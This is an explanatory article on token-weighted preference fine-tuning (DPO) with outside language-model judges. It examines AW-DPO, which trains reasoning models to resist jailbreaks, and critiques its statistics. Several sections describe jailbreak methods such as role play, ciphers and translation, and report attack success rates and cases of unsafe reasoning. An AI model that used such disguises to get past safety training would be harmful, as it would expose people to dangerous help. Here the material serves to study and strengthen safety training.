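# Using an outside language model to weight tokens in preference fine-tuning: method, cost and reliability

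## What token weighting changes in preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen (better) response and a rejected (worse) one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the judge of each pair as "a human, or a strong LLM" (large language model).

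For some years the usual way to learn from such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers trained a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score, and then trained the language model by trial and error to produce responses with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function can replace both steps. A loss function is a formula whose value training drives down through small changes to the model's parameters. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), involves two models. The policy is the model in training. The reference model is a frozen copy from before preference training, and the loss compares the policy with it so that the policy does not stray too far. For one preference pair the loss is

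$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta M), \qquad M = R(y^+) - R(y^-), \qquad R(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. Here $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The symbol $p(y)$ stands for the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ after the prompt, and $q(y)$ for the probability under the reference model. The logarithm of their quotient, $R(y)$, is the log-ratio. It is zero where the two models agree, positive where the policy has come to favour the response and negative where it has turned away from it. The difference $M$ between the two log-ratios is the margin. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$, often about 0.1, sets how tightly the reference model holds the policy.

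At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin widens. This can happen even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response loses probability faster.

DPO adjusts the strength of its updates from pair to pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, includes a factor that is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. But that factor is one number for the whole pair, so it applies equally to every word in a response.

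### Every token has weight 1

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they assign a probability to each token given everything before it. The probability of a response is the product of these token probabilities. Its log-ratio is therefore a sum, with one term per token:

$$R(y) = \sum_{t} \ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = \log\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

In this notation $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the text before it, including the prompt. The margin becomes

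$$M = \sum_{t\,\in\, y^+} \ell_t \;-\; \sum_{t\,\in\, y^-} \ell_t$$

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that DPO gives every token a weight of 1, regardless of how much it contributes to the quality of the response.

Suppose the prompt asks how many pencils there are in seven boxes of 12. The chosen response is "There are 84." The rejected response is "Each box holds 12 pencils, so seven boxes hold 7 × 12 = 74 pencils altogether." Only the number 74 is wrong. The rest of the sentence is fluent, restates the problem correctly and chooses the right operation. DPO still pushes down the probability of every token in the response, including those in the steps a good answer would need. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arithmetic example and argues that the case is typical, because a rejected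 response is rarely wrong from beginning to end.

The damage depends on how the chosen response is worded. If it were the same sentence with 84 in place of 74, all the tokens before the number would have the same context in both responses, so their log-ratios would be equal and cancel exactly in the margin. The words after the number, "pencils altogether", would not cancel exactly, because they follow 84 in one response and 74 in the other. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes responses that differ by one token. If that token is the last one, DPO behaves as intended, raising the probability of the chosen token and lowering that of the rejected one. If it is in the middle and the responses then continue identically, a DPO step will probably lower the log-probability of both responses.

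In some applications, the preferred and rejected outputs are often nearly identical. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains models to extract structured records from text, where a good and a bad output may share all their brackets and field names and differ in a single label. The update then spreads over formatting tokens instead of concentrating on the label, which the paper calls gradient dilution. It also finds that the margin between the two outputs can improve while the correct label loses probability. The same effect on whole responses is called probability displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* lists more than ten works that report it. Equal token weights only partly explain the effect, because the loss constrains only the margin and not the probability of either output.

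There is also evidence that DPO handles equal weights better than the pencil example suggests. *From r to Q* (2024) reports a test on a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers altered a correct summary so that it gave a more senior job and a higher salary than the source text, and computed $\beta\ell_t$ for each token. The values stood out on the tokens of the false statements and were comparable elsewhere. A plausible reason is that ordinary words appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so over many pairs the pushes on them roughly cancel out, while the pushes on errors accumulate. However, the test was qualitative, and Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) reply in *TIS-DPO* that a model that can locate errors after training was not necessarily trained efficiently. Since DPO can learn which words matter without token weights, the case for using them is that they give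 a cleaner signal.

### The weighted margin

Token weighting puts a coefficient on each term:

$$M_w = \sum_{t\,\in\, y^+} w_t\,\ell_t \;-\; \sum_{t\,\in\, y^-} w_t\,\ell_t$$

The token weight $w_t$ is a number, normally zero or greater, that sets how much one token's log-ratio counts. Setting every $w_t$ to 1 recovers DPO, and setting one to 0 removes that token from the comparison. Often all the tokens in a segment (a longer stretch such as a sentence, the reasoning or the final answer) share a single weight. The weights are constants during each update, so a token with weight 0.1 contributes a tenth of the gradient it would at weight 1, apart from any change in the factor that applies to the whole pair. The weighted loss has the same form as the DPO loss but no longer follows exactly from Rafailov and colleagues' derivation.

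If the rejected response in the pencil example has 20 tokens and one is wrong, that token carries 5 percent of the total weight under DPO. If the wrong token gets a weight of 1 and the other 19 get 0.1 each, its share rises to 1/2.9, or about 34 percent.

The total has also fallen, from 20 to 2.9, so the rejected response now counts for much less. Either change could therefore explain an improvement. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model, weighting only the rejected tokens and using a very small $\beta$ of 0.002, at which plain DPO collapses. One control run gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of their computed weights. Another drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The uniform weights recovered much of the lost stability, so a good part of the benefit came from a milder penalty. The computed weights still scored 2.09 points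 higher than the uniform ones and 3.36 points higher than the random ones. Random weights therefore did worse than uniform ones, so a source of weights has to be informative to be worth using.

Unequal weights also prevent shared text from cancelling out. If both responses open with the same words, and those words have weight 1 in the chosen response and 0.2 in the rejected one, their terms no longer sum to zero, and a net weight of 0.8 remains in favour of the opening. This may be harmless or even useful when the opening is correct, but someone who assigns weights to each response separately may not expect it.

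### Where the weights come from

The formula is easy to write and program, but obtaining the weights $w_t$ is hard because a preference pair records only which response is better, not why. Existing methods get the weights from four sources.

- People can mark the good and bad parts of each response, which gives a direct human judgment but costs a great deal of labour.
- A trained reward model can supply a score for each token; in a related design, Liu and colleagues train one copy of the model towards the chosen responses and another towards the rejected ones, and take the gap between their probabilities as the token's reward.
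- The policy's own signals, such as its probabilities, gradients or patterns of attention, can serve as weights without any outside opinion. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, for example, derive them from how probable the policy finds each token compared with the others in the batch.
- An external judge can read the responses and score their parts.

An external judge is a separate, ready-made, instruction-tuned model (one that its developer has already trained to follow written requests) which the trainer prompts to score responses or parts of them. Nobody trains it for this particular purpose, and this is what separates it from a reward model. Some judges are commercial: a company offers them only through a paid interface and keeps the model's parameters to itself. An open-weight judge is one whose parameters anybody can download, store and run again unchanged. (The "weights" in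 that expression are the model's parameters and have nothing to do with token weights.)

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, give an early and complete case of the practice. It has five steps.

1. Choose the unit to score. A whole response is too coarse, and a single token is often too small for a sensible verdict. Li and colleagues split each response into sentences at the closing punctuation.
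2. Prompt the judge. The prompt contains a rubric, the written instructions and scale for the scores. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, to score every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each quality so that one score would not colour another.
3. Convert the scores to weights. Li and colleagues combine the five scores into one number per sentence and multiply the log-ratio of every token in that sentence by it. The conversion needs care, because a score for quality is not yet a weight: a correct sentence in a rejected response deserves a high score, but a low weight if the aim is to spare it.
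4. Store the weights beside the preference pairs.
5. Train the policy with the weighted loss. The training program reads the stored numbers, and the judge plays no further part.

Steps 2 to 4 make up offline annotation. The judge scores the whole dataset once, before training, and every later training run can reuse the result. This suits DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not need new responses from the policy.

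Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, object to all fixed weights of this kind because they go stale. They tracked which tokens mattered most by the policy's own measure during training. In one run of their method, only 33.6 percent of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end. This is a strong argument against freezing the policy's own early signals. It applies less directly to a judge's verdict, because an error such as 7 × 12 = 74 remains an error throughout training. However, the amount the policy still has to learn from that token can change, and a stored weight does not reflect this.

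### Three roles for a judge

Descriptions of preference training often mention "an LLM judge" without making clear what it judged. One model can fill three roles, and each affects the outcome differently.

| Role | What the judge reads | What it returns | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A prompt and two or more responses | A verdict on which response is better | The direction of training: which response DPO favours |
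| Weighting | A response and its parts | A score for each part | The strength of the push on each token |
| Grading | Answers from the finished model to test prompts | A score or a win rate | The conclusion about whether the method worked |

Preference labels are assigned before token weights and limit what weighting can do. As long as the weights stay at zero or above, they can soften the effect of a wrong label but cannot reverse it. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers about the capital of Australia, one naming Canberra and the other Sydney. If an annotator swaps the labels, the Canberra answer is marked as rejected. A judge that then gives "Canberra" a high weight as the decisive token strengthens the training against the correct answer.

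Huang and colleagues used different language models for labelling, weighting and grading in one study. For the labels in their main dataset, GPT-4 had graded four responses to each prompt. The best became the chosen response, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. For the weights, they prompted the starting model itself to say which of the two responses was better, "A" or "B". Although this prompt resembles a request for a label, they discarded the answer and kept only a record of which tokens the model had attended to while producing it. The weights therefore came from the model's own signal, not an external judge. For grading, they used AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, three public tests in which a language model assesses the answers.

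When the same model, or two models from one company, do both the weighting and the grading, a higher grade may partly reflect shared preferences. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to score sentences and GPT-4 Turbo, also from OpenAI, to grade the results. On Arena-Hard, one of their two models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, had a win rate of 29.4 percent after DPO and 30.3 percent after training with GPT-4o's scores. That difference is well within the confidence interval of roughly two points either way. Even a larger gain would not have shown whether the answers were better or only closer to what OpenAI's models prefer. Determining that would require grading by people or by another developer's model.

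## A complete example: scoring the reasoning and the answer separately for safety

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (AW-DPO; Hu, Datla and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses a simpler design than 2D-DPO, in which the judge scored every sentence for five qualities. AW-DPO is meant for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The judge scores the reasoning and the answer separately for one quality, harmfulness. The method then gives one weight to all the tokens of the reasoning and another to all the tokens of the answer.

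The aim is to make models refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them with jailbreaks such as role play, ciphers or translation into less common languages. Hu and colleagues suspected that ordinary safety training teaches a model to recognize what harmful requests look like, but not to work out why they are harmful. To test this, they disabled the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that were most useful for telling right from wrong answers to reasoning questions. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy on such questions fell from 41.4 to 23.8 percent, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 100 to 99.6 percent. Those prompts were mostly direct requests, so the test shows that plain refusals do not depend on these heads, but not that jailbreaks succeed because models fail to reason.

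Before any preference training, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their models to reason about safety, using 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety-related ones. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning linking each question to its answer. The fine-tuned models put their reasoning between two markers, so a program can separate it from the answer without a judge.

Some jailbreaks still worked. In about 15 percent of the failures, the reasoning and the answer did not match. Either correct reasoning led to an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning came before a safe one. Hu and colleagues base their case for separate weights on these mismatches. They expect DPO to handle the other 85 percent, where a single judgment of the whole response is enough.

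The share varies with the model and the prompts. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open-weight reasoning model, to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts. The reasoning and the answer were both unsafe in 52.1 percent of responses. Another 25.2 percent had unsafe reasoning and a safe answer, and only 1.3 percent had safe reasoning and an unsafe answer. About a third of the responses with any unsafe part were therefore mismatched.

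### From five samples to a weighted pair

AW-DPO turns a harmful prompt into training data in five steps.

1. Sample *k* responses from the model that has learned to reason about safety. Hu and colleagues set *k* to 5 and took their prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes disguised harmful requests.
2. Have the judge, GPT-4o, score the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole response. It sees the user's prompt each time.
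3. Keep pairs whose whole-response scores differ by more than a threshold, set at 0.5. The less harmful response becomes the chosen one.
4. Compute one weight for the reasoning and one for the answer from the scores of the parts.
5. Train the policy on the weighted pairs.

The judge therefore does both labelling and weighting, two of the roles described earlier. If it scores a whole response wrongly, it can reverse the direction of training as well as change its strength.

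Scores run from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (maximally harmful). The rubric combines a policy on forbidden uses, such as crime, physical harm and deception, with a five-band scale. A clear refusal scores 0. A vague reply that gives no active help scores up to 0.25, and a reply that engages with the request without clear safety awareness scores up to 0.5. Clearly unsafe content or partial help scores between 0.5 and 0.75, and full cooperation scores above that. One band in the rubric is printed as "0.0-2.5", presumably a slip for "0.0-0.25". The instructions are also inconsistent, since they call for three scores in a structured list and later for only a single number.

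The judge scores the reasoning on the same scale, although the scale's wording describes how far a reply helps the user. Faulty reasoning is not always harmful in this sense. For example, a model might wrongly conclude that a request is innocent without revealing anything dangerous. The judge could then give the reasoning a low score, even though errors like this motivated the method.

If two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 differ by more than 0.5, one must be below 0.5 and the other above it. The paper's appendix swaps the labels, calling responses that score below 0.5 "rejected" and those above it "accepted". Training with those labels would push the model towards harmful responses. The results rule out that reading, so the error is almost certainly in the wording and not in the program.

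### How the scores become weights

For each part, Hu and colleagues subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. Writing $h$ for a harmfulness score, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer, the differences are

$$d_r = h_r^{+} - h_r^{-}, \qquad d_a = h_a^{+} - h_a^{-}$$

and the weights are each part's share of their sum:

$$w_r = \frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}, \qquad w_a = \frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}$$

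A negative difference means the chosen response is safer in that part. When both differences are negative, the minus signs cancel, and the weights are positive and add up to 1.

The policy then learns from two DPO losses, one for each part:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AW-DPO}} = w_r\,\big[-\log\sigma(\beta M_r)\big] + w_a\,\big[-\log\sigma(\beta M_a)\big]$$

Here $M_r$ is the margin over the reasoning tokens alone, and $M_a$ is the margin over the answer tokens alone. The weights are outside the logistic function, unlike those in the weighted margin $M_w$. Hu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2.

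The invented scores below show how the formula works. Each pair lists the chosen response's score first, and every example assumes the whole-response scores differ enough to pass the filter.

| Situation | Reasoning scores | Answer scores | $d_r$ | $d_a$ | $w_r$ | $w_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response safer in both parts | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning equally harmful | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
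| Chosen reasoning slightly worse | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| Differences nearly cancel | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6 | 7 |
| Differences cancel exactly | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7 | +0.6 | −0.6 | undefined | undefined |

When the chosen response is safer in both parts, the formula works as intended. Most of the difference is in the answer, so each answer token gets a larger weight than each reasoning token. But the reasoning is usually longer than the answer. With 200 reasoning tokens at weight 0.2 and 50 answer tokens at weight 0.8, each part has a total weight of 40.

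The reasoning in both responses is equally harmful, so AW-DPO gives it a weight of 0. DPO would instead raise the probability of the chosen response's harmful reasoning along with its safe answer. AW-DPO avoids this, but the policy doesn't learn to reason more safely from this pair. Hu and colleagues describe the method as putting more weight on the more harmful part, but the formula puts more weight on the part where the two responses differ most in harmfulness.

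### When a weight turns negative

If the chosen response is safer overall but its reasoning scores worse, the reasoning weight becomes negative. Lowering the total loss then means raising the reasoning loss, which moves the policy away from the chosen reasoning and towards the rejected reasoning. That direction makes sense because the rejected reasoning is safer.

The trouble is that nothing stops the push. An ordinary DPO loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient fades as the margin widens in the right direction. The reasoning loss has no upper limit, so multiplying it by −1/3 gives a quantity with no lower limit:

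| $\beta M_r$ | Reasoning loss | Loss × (−1/3) | Strength of the push on $\beta M_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.23 | 0.17 |
| −5 | 5.01 | −1.67 | 0.33 |
| −10 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.33 |

The push doubles at first and then stays near its maximum however far the margin has moved. The policy can keep lowering the total loss by making the chosen reasoning ever less probable, even after it has learned everything useful from the pair. Training for a few passes at a low learning rate limits the damage, and Hu and colleagues made only three passes. Near-cancellation is more dangerous, because it produces large weights that a change of 0.1 in one score can alter drastically. Differences of +0.7 and −0.6, for instance, give weights of 7 and −6, and training then pushes hard towards the more harmful reasoning and the more harmful answer.

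Neither the paper's method section nor its appendices mention clipping negative weights, taking absolute values or discarding such pairs. The threshold of 0.5 applies to the whole-response scores, so the scores for the reasoning or the answer can still disagree with them. Hu and colleagues promised to release the full code once the paper was accepted, which could show whether their program handles these cases.

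They do multiply both weights by a scaling factor, $\alpha = 0.2$, because they found it stabilizes the loss. This shrinks weights of −1/3 and 4/3 to about −0.07 and 0.27 but leaves their signs and ratio unchanged. The weights are still undefined when the denominator is zero.

The paper does not report how often weights turned negative. Yun and colleagues' figures suggest that small negative weights could be common in models that often produce unsafe reasoning. A response with unsafe reasoning and a safe answer will often be paired with one that is unsafe in both parts. Their reasoning scores may then be so close, say 0.8 and 0.7, that a slight inconsistency in the judge's scoring determines the weight's sign.

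Yun and colleagues avoid the problem in their own method, SaLT-DPO. They also sample five responses per prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scores the reasoning and the answer separately, here from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest). They convert the five scores for each part into positive target shares that add up to 1, then train the policy to match both sets of shares. A response with the safest answer but poor reasoning gets a large share for its answer and a small one for its reasoning. Neither the reasoning loss nor the answer loss can fall indefinitely.

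### Results on four models

The safety test was *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which contains 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. Each request is also rewritten in 20 ways, including slang, appeals to logic, ciphers and other languages, for a total of 9,240 prompts. The attack success rate is the share of prompts for which the model provides the harmful help, so lower is better. Xie and colleagues also trained a small model to grade the responses, but Hu and colleagues do not say which grader they used. To measure utility, Hu and colleagues used accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

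| Model | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, AW-DPO | Successful prompts out of 9,240 | Utility, DPO | Utility, AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.11% | 3.41% | 842 → 315 | 41.45% | 45.23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04% | 0.58% | 96 → 54 | 50.64% | 48.52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00% | 0.81% | 92 → 75 | 57.98% | 58.27% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.78% | 0.91% | 349 → 84 | 41.45% | 54.70% |

Average attack success was lower with AW-DPO on all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was only 17 prompts, which chance could produce even if the prompts were independent. They are not independent, because each request appears 21 times in different forms. On Llama-3.2-3B, attacks succeeded on 42 fewer prompts with AW-DPO, but utility was 2.12 points lower.

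The large gains on the other two models come almost entirely from prompts in other languages. The published averages are consistent with the 20 rewritings being split into six writing styles, five kinds of persuasion, four encodings and five languages, so prompts can be counted by group. On Mistral-7B, AW-DPO prevented 265 more successful attacks than DPO, 257 of them in the language group. On Llama-2-7B, it prevented 527 more, 490 of them in that group. On the original 440 requests, Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with AW-DPO, complying with 37 compared with 29 under DPO.

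This pattern probably has little to do with the weights. According to the paper, the DPO models started from safety training without written reasoning and then learned from BeaverTails, an existing set of preference pairs. The AW-DPO models started from safety training with reasoning and then learned from pairs of their own responses. Before any preference training, Mistral-7B complied with 52.9 percent of the foreign-language prompts after safety training without reasoning, but only 8.2 percent after safety training with it. For Llama-2-7B, the rates were 50.3 and 7.8 percent. The AW-DPO models therefore had most of their advantage in other languages before the judge scored any responses.

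One of the utility figures is also doubtful. The February 2026 preprint reports the same DPO average (41.45 percent) and standard deviation (12.55 percent) for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Two models from different developers are unlikely to match to two decimal places on both, and a copying error is a more plausible explanation. This matters because Hu and colleagues cite Mistral's fall from 48.32 to 41.45 percent as an example of DPO harming utility. If the entry belongs to Llama-2-7B, AW-DPO's 13-point advantage on Mistral-7B has no support. The paper also repeats another pair, 59.41 and 14.03 percent, for two training runs, although those runs at least involve closely related models.

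The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a larger effect than the choice of method. Hu and colleagues tried five learning rates with AW-DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, and attack success ranged from 0.58 to 7.57 percent. They used the best rate, 0.000001, for that model and half that rate for the other models. At the lower rate, attacks on Llama-3.2-3B would have succeeded on 1.85 percent of prompts, or about 171, compared with 96 for DPO, with nearly the same utility. The search used SORRY-Bench, which also supplies the final results, and the paper reports no similar search for DPO.

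### A comparison on the same data

A fairer test appears in the appendix. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and with AW-DPO on the same preference pairs. Average attack success was 1.83 percent with DPO and 0.81 percent with AW-DPO, while utility was 57.66 and 58.27 percent. In numbers of prompts, the results are:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Successful attacks, DPO | Successful attacks, AW-DPO |
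|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 440 | 8 | 8 |
| Writing styles | 2,640 | 32 | 23 |
| Persuasion | 2,200 | 15 | 12 |
| Encodings and ciphers | 1,760 | 76 | 2 |
| Other languages | 2,200 | 38 | 30 |
| All | 9,240 | 169 | 75 |

AW-DPO did at least as well as DPO in every group, which is the paper's best evidence for the method. But 74 of the 94 prompts it gained were encoded. The DPO model's results varied widely among the four encodings, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points around an average of 4.3 percent, so one or two encodings probably account for most of its failures. Without the encoded prompts, the gap is 20 prompts (93 to 73), which could still be due to chance. The paper reports only one training run per method. A second run with a different random seed would show whether DPO regularly produces this weakness to encoded prompts or whether it was an accident of that run.

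Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge's weights, because AW-DPO also splits the loss in two, which would change the training even if each part had a fixed weight of one half. The missing controls are fixed weights and random weights, such as Dutulescu and colleagues used, and weights shuffled among the pairs. Hu and colleagues varied the scaling factor $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, and attack success stayed between 0.57 and 0.69 percent. Because $\alpha$ multiplies the whole loss, this shows that the results do not depend on the loss's overall size, but it does not test the balance between reasoning and answer.

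They also did not train with scores from another judge. They reworded the instructions to GPT-4o and compared the new scores with the old ones, but they did not train a model on the new scores, so the effect of rewording on the finished policy is unknown.

The results also cannot show whether AW-DPO reduced the failures that motivated it, the 15 percent in which the reasoning and the answer disagreed. They give one attack success rate for each type of prompt and do not separate unsafe reasoning from unsafe answers.

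Yun and colleagues did measure this for SaLT-DPO. On StrongREJECT, the share of responses with unsafe reasoning and a safe answer fell from 25.2 to 5.8 percent. When they removed the separate loss for the reasoning but kept another that scores each whole response by its less safe part, 40.3 percent of the reasoning was unsafe, compared with 6.7 percent for the full method. GPT-4o graded these results and GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores, so the gain may partly reflect preferences the two OpenAI models share. Yun and colleagues cite AW-DPO but did not test against it.

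SaLT-DPO's result supports scoring the reasoning separately, but it doesn't support the weights that AW-DPO computes, because SaLT-DPO adds the reasoning loss and the answer loss with equal weight. Its judge determines which responses the policy should favour for each part, but not how much the reasoning counts relative to the answer. AW-DPO's gains might also come from treating the two parts separately, and a run with both weights fixed at one half would test that.

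## Choosing what the judge scores and mapping its answer to tokens

AW-DPO's two-part scoring gives every token of the reasoning, often hundreds of them, the same weight. A judge can also score sentences, quote the phrases that matter, score single words, or rewrite the response so that the changed words get the weight. Scoring smaller units can locate an error more precisely, but it is harder for the judge and for the program that turns the judge's answer into token weights.

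Much of the evidence on fine units comes from reinforcement learning rather than from preference losses such as DPO. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the policy writes new responses during training and rewards make their tokens more or less probable. Consulting a large judge about every new response would be slow, so researchers have it label a fixed set of responses and train a smaller reward model to imitate the labels. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so it can use the judge's labels directly.

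PPO also spreads each reward to earlier tokens, so a token just before a penalized phrase is partly penalized too. In DPO, a token weight scales only that token's own log-ratio. Units that work well in PPO might therefore suit DPO, but PPO experiments don't test this.

### Sentences and reasoning steps

In 2D-DPO, the judge scores whole sentences. The program that split the response already has the start and end positions of each sentence, so the judge does not have to quote anything.

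The benefit depended on the starting model. For Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues report an Arena-Hard win rate of 3.7 percent with DPO and 6.9 percent with 2D-DPO, with confidence intervals of about one point either way. For the more thoroughly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 25.9 and 27.0 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The scores may not account for all of the larger gain, because 2D-DPO also drops surplus sentences from the longer response and pairs good sentences from the chosen response with poor ones from the rejected response.

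Sentence scores fail when an error is much smaller than a sentence. The rejected pencil response is a single sentence, so a low score for it applies to the wrong number and all the correct words around it. Splitting at punctuation can also go wrong at decimals and abbreviations, and in code or lists that have no full stops.

For mathematics, a reasoning step is often a more natural unit. Step-DPO (2024) uses GPT-4 to help find the first faulty step in a solution, then pairs that step with a correct one that follows the same correct earlier steps. The preference loss compares only this one step and needs no numerical score. The method depends on finding the right step. If the judge picks a step after the first error, the shared steps already contain that error, and if it picks one before the error, training discourages a correct step.

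### Quoted spans

A judge can mark a shorter stretch by quoting it. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for reinforcement learning on summaries, programs and general questions. GPT-4o answers six questions about each summary's strengths and weaknesses, writes a one-paragraph critique, and quotes up to two phrases that help the summary and up to two that harm it. For programs, the prompt also includes test results, so the judge does not have to predict whether the code works.

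Each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. About 30 percent of the tokens in the summaries have a nonzero reward. Wang and colleagues then train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write similar critiques and quotations, and use it as the reward model for PPO.

When the judge wrote a critique before choosing spans, average accuracy on four programming tests was 66.1 percent, compared with 59.2 percent when it chose them without one. Ordinary PPO, which gives each program a single score, reached 62.5 percent, so spans chosen without a critique did worse than no spans. On summaries, both versions beat ordinary PPO.

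Training a reward model adds another source of error. On general questions, GPT-4o marked only 46 percent of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model found only 22 percent of those GPT-4o had marked. Yet three human reviewers accepted 82 percent of the reward model's annotations on a sample of 100. The reviewers could accept annotations that differed from GPT-4o's because different phrases can be reasonable choices for the same response.

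People also choose different spans. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked what they liked and disliked in the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better, but their agreement on exact spans was negligible. They weren't asked to mark every fault, so they didn't necessarily approve of the phrases they left unmarked.

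A more basic limit of quotations is that a judge cannot quote what a text leaves out. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the critique is that a summary omits the writer's fear of rejection, but the judge marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. Their rubric allows this because it counts less important phrases as poor if something more important could replace them. But the penalty then falls on words that may be accurate.

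### Single words

Scoring every word avoids the need for the judge to quote text, and works best when the output is short. In *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to suggest web searches from a user's history. They asked Llama 3 70B to score each word 1 if it was relevant to that history and 0 if not, and to judge the suggested searches as a whole. They then trained a reward model on both, using the overall judgment to constrain the average of the word scores.

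On a public dataset, 50.0 percent of the suggestions were relevant after training with word rewards, compared with 47.65 percent after ordinary PPO. Chance could produce this difference, which is 47 more relevant suggestions in 2,000 test cases. On private search-engine data, the gaps were between 2 and 4 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly.

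In ordinary prose, it is hard to say how much words like "the" or "so" contribute to an answer's quality. When Wang and colleagues replaced phrases with dense token labels, the labels covered about 70 percent of the tokens, mostly verbs and function words. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences with a human-written summary. PPO with dense labels barely raised the score, from 0.195 to 0.196, while PPO with phrases raised it to 0.291. Dense labels also make the judge's output longer and more expensive.

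In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried word scores as an alternative to their own method, FIGA, which takes its weights from edits. ChatGPT read a weak response and a better one, then scored each word from 0 to 5 for how much it improved the answer. Words it skipped got a default weight of 0.3. The researchers compared the two methods with FIGA's penalty on bad words switched off. The average over several tests was 34.2 with edits, 31.4 with ChatGPT's scores as weights, and 31.6 when every word with a nonzero score counted equally.

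Most of that gap comes from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. Without it, the averages are 33.7, 33.0 and 32.8. Edits still score highest, but by less than a point. The word scores came from a 2023 model, so newer judges may do better.

### Edits

When the judge edits the response instead of scoring it, it makes as few changes as possible, and a program finds the tokens that changed. If the judge changes 74 to 84 in the pencil response, the weight goes to "84" in the new version and "74" in the old one. The program can split both versions with the policy's tokenizer, so it doesn't have to map the judge's words to tokens.

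FIGA is an early form of this idea. Guo and colleagues gave ChatGPT a weak response and a good reference answer, and had it pick the response's main fault, such as inaccuracy, missing detail or poor structure. They then used a prompt written for that fault to have ChatGPT revise the response while staying close to the original. The revisions took 39 editing operations on average, compared with 76 to turn the original into the reference answer. By a reward model's scores, the revisions closed 57 percent of the quality gap between the original and the reference.

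The program aligns the two versions by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Added or substituted tokens in the revision get a weight of 1, deleted or replaced tokens in the original get a penalty of 0.5, and unchanged tokens get 0. FIGA uses these weights in a fine-tuning loss that directly raises or lowers the policy's token probabilities. It doesn't use reinforcement learning, DPO or a reference model.

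Some of the deleted words were not wrong. When Guo and colleagues penalized every deleted or replaced token, the model's average score fell from 31.7 before training to 28.1. When they penalized only tokens that the policy gave a probability above about 55 percent, the average was 34.9. The drop may be partly because FIGA's loss, like AW-DPO's with a negative weight, has no lower limit.

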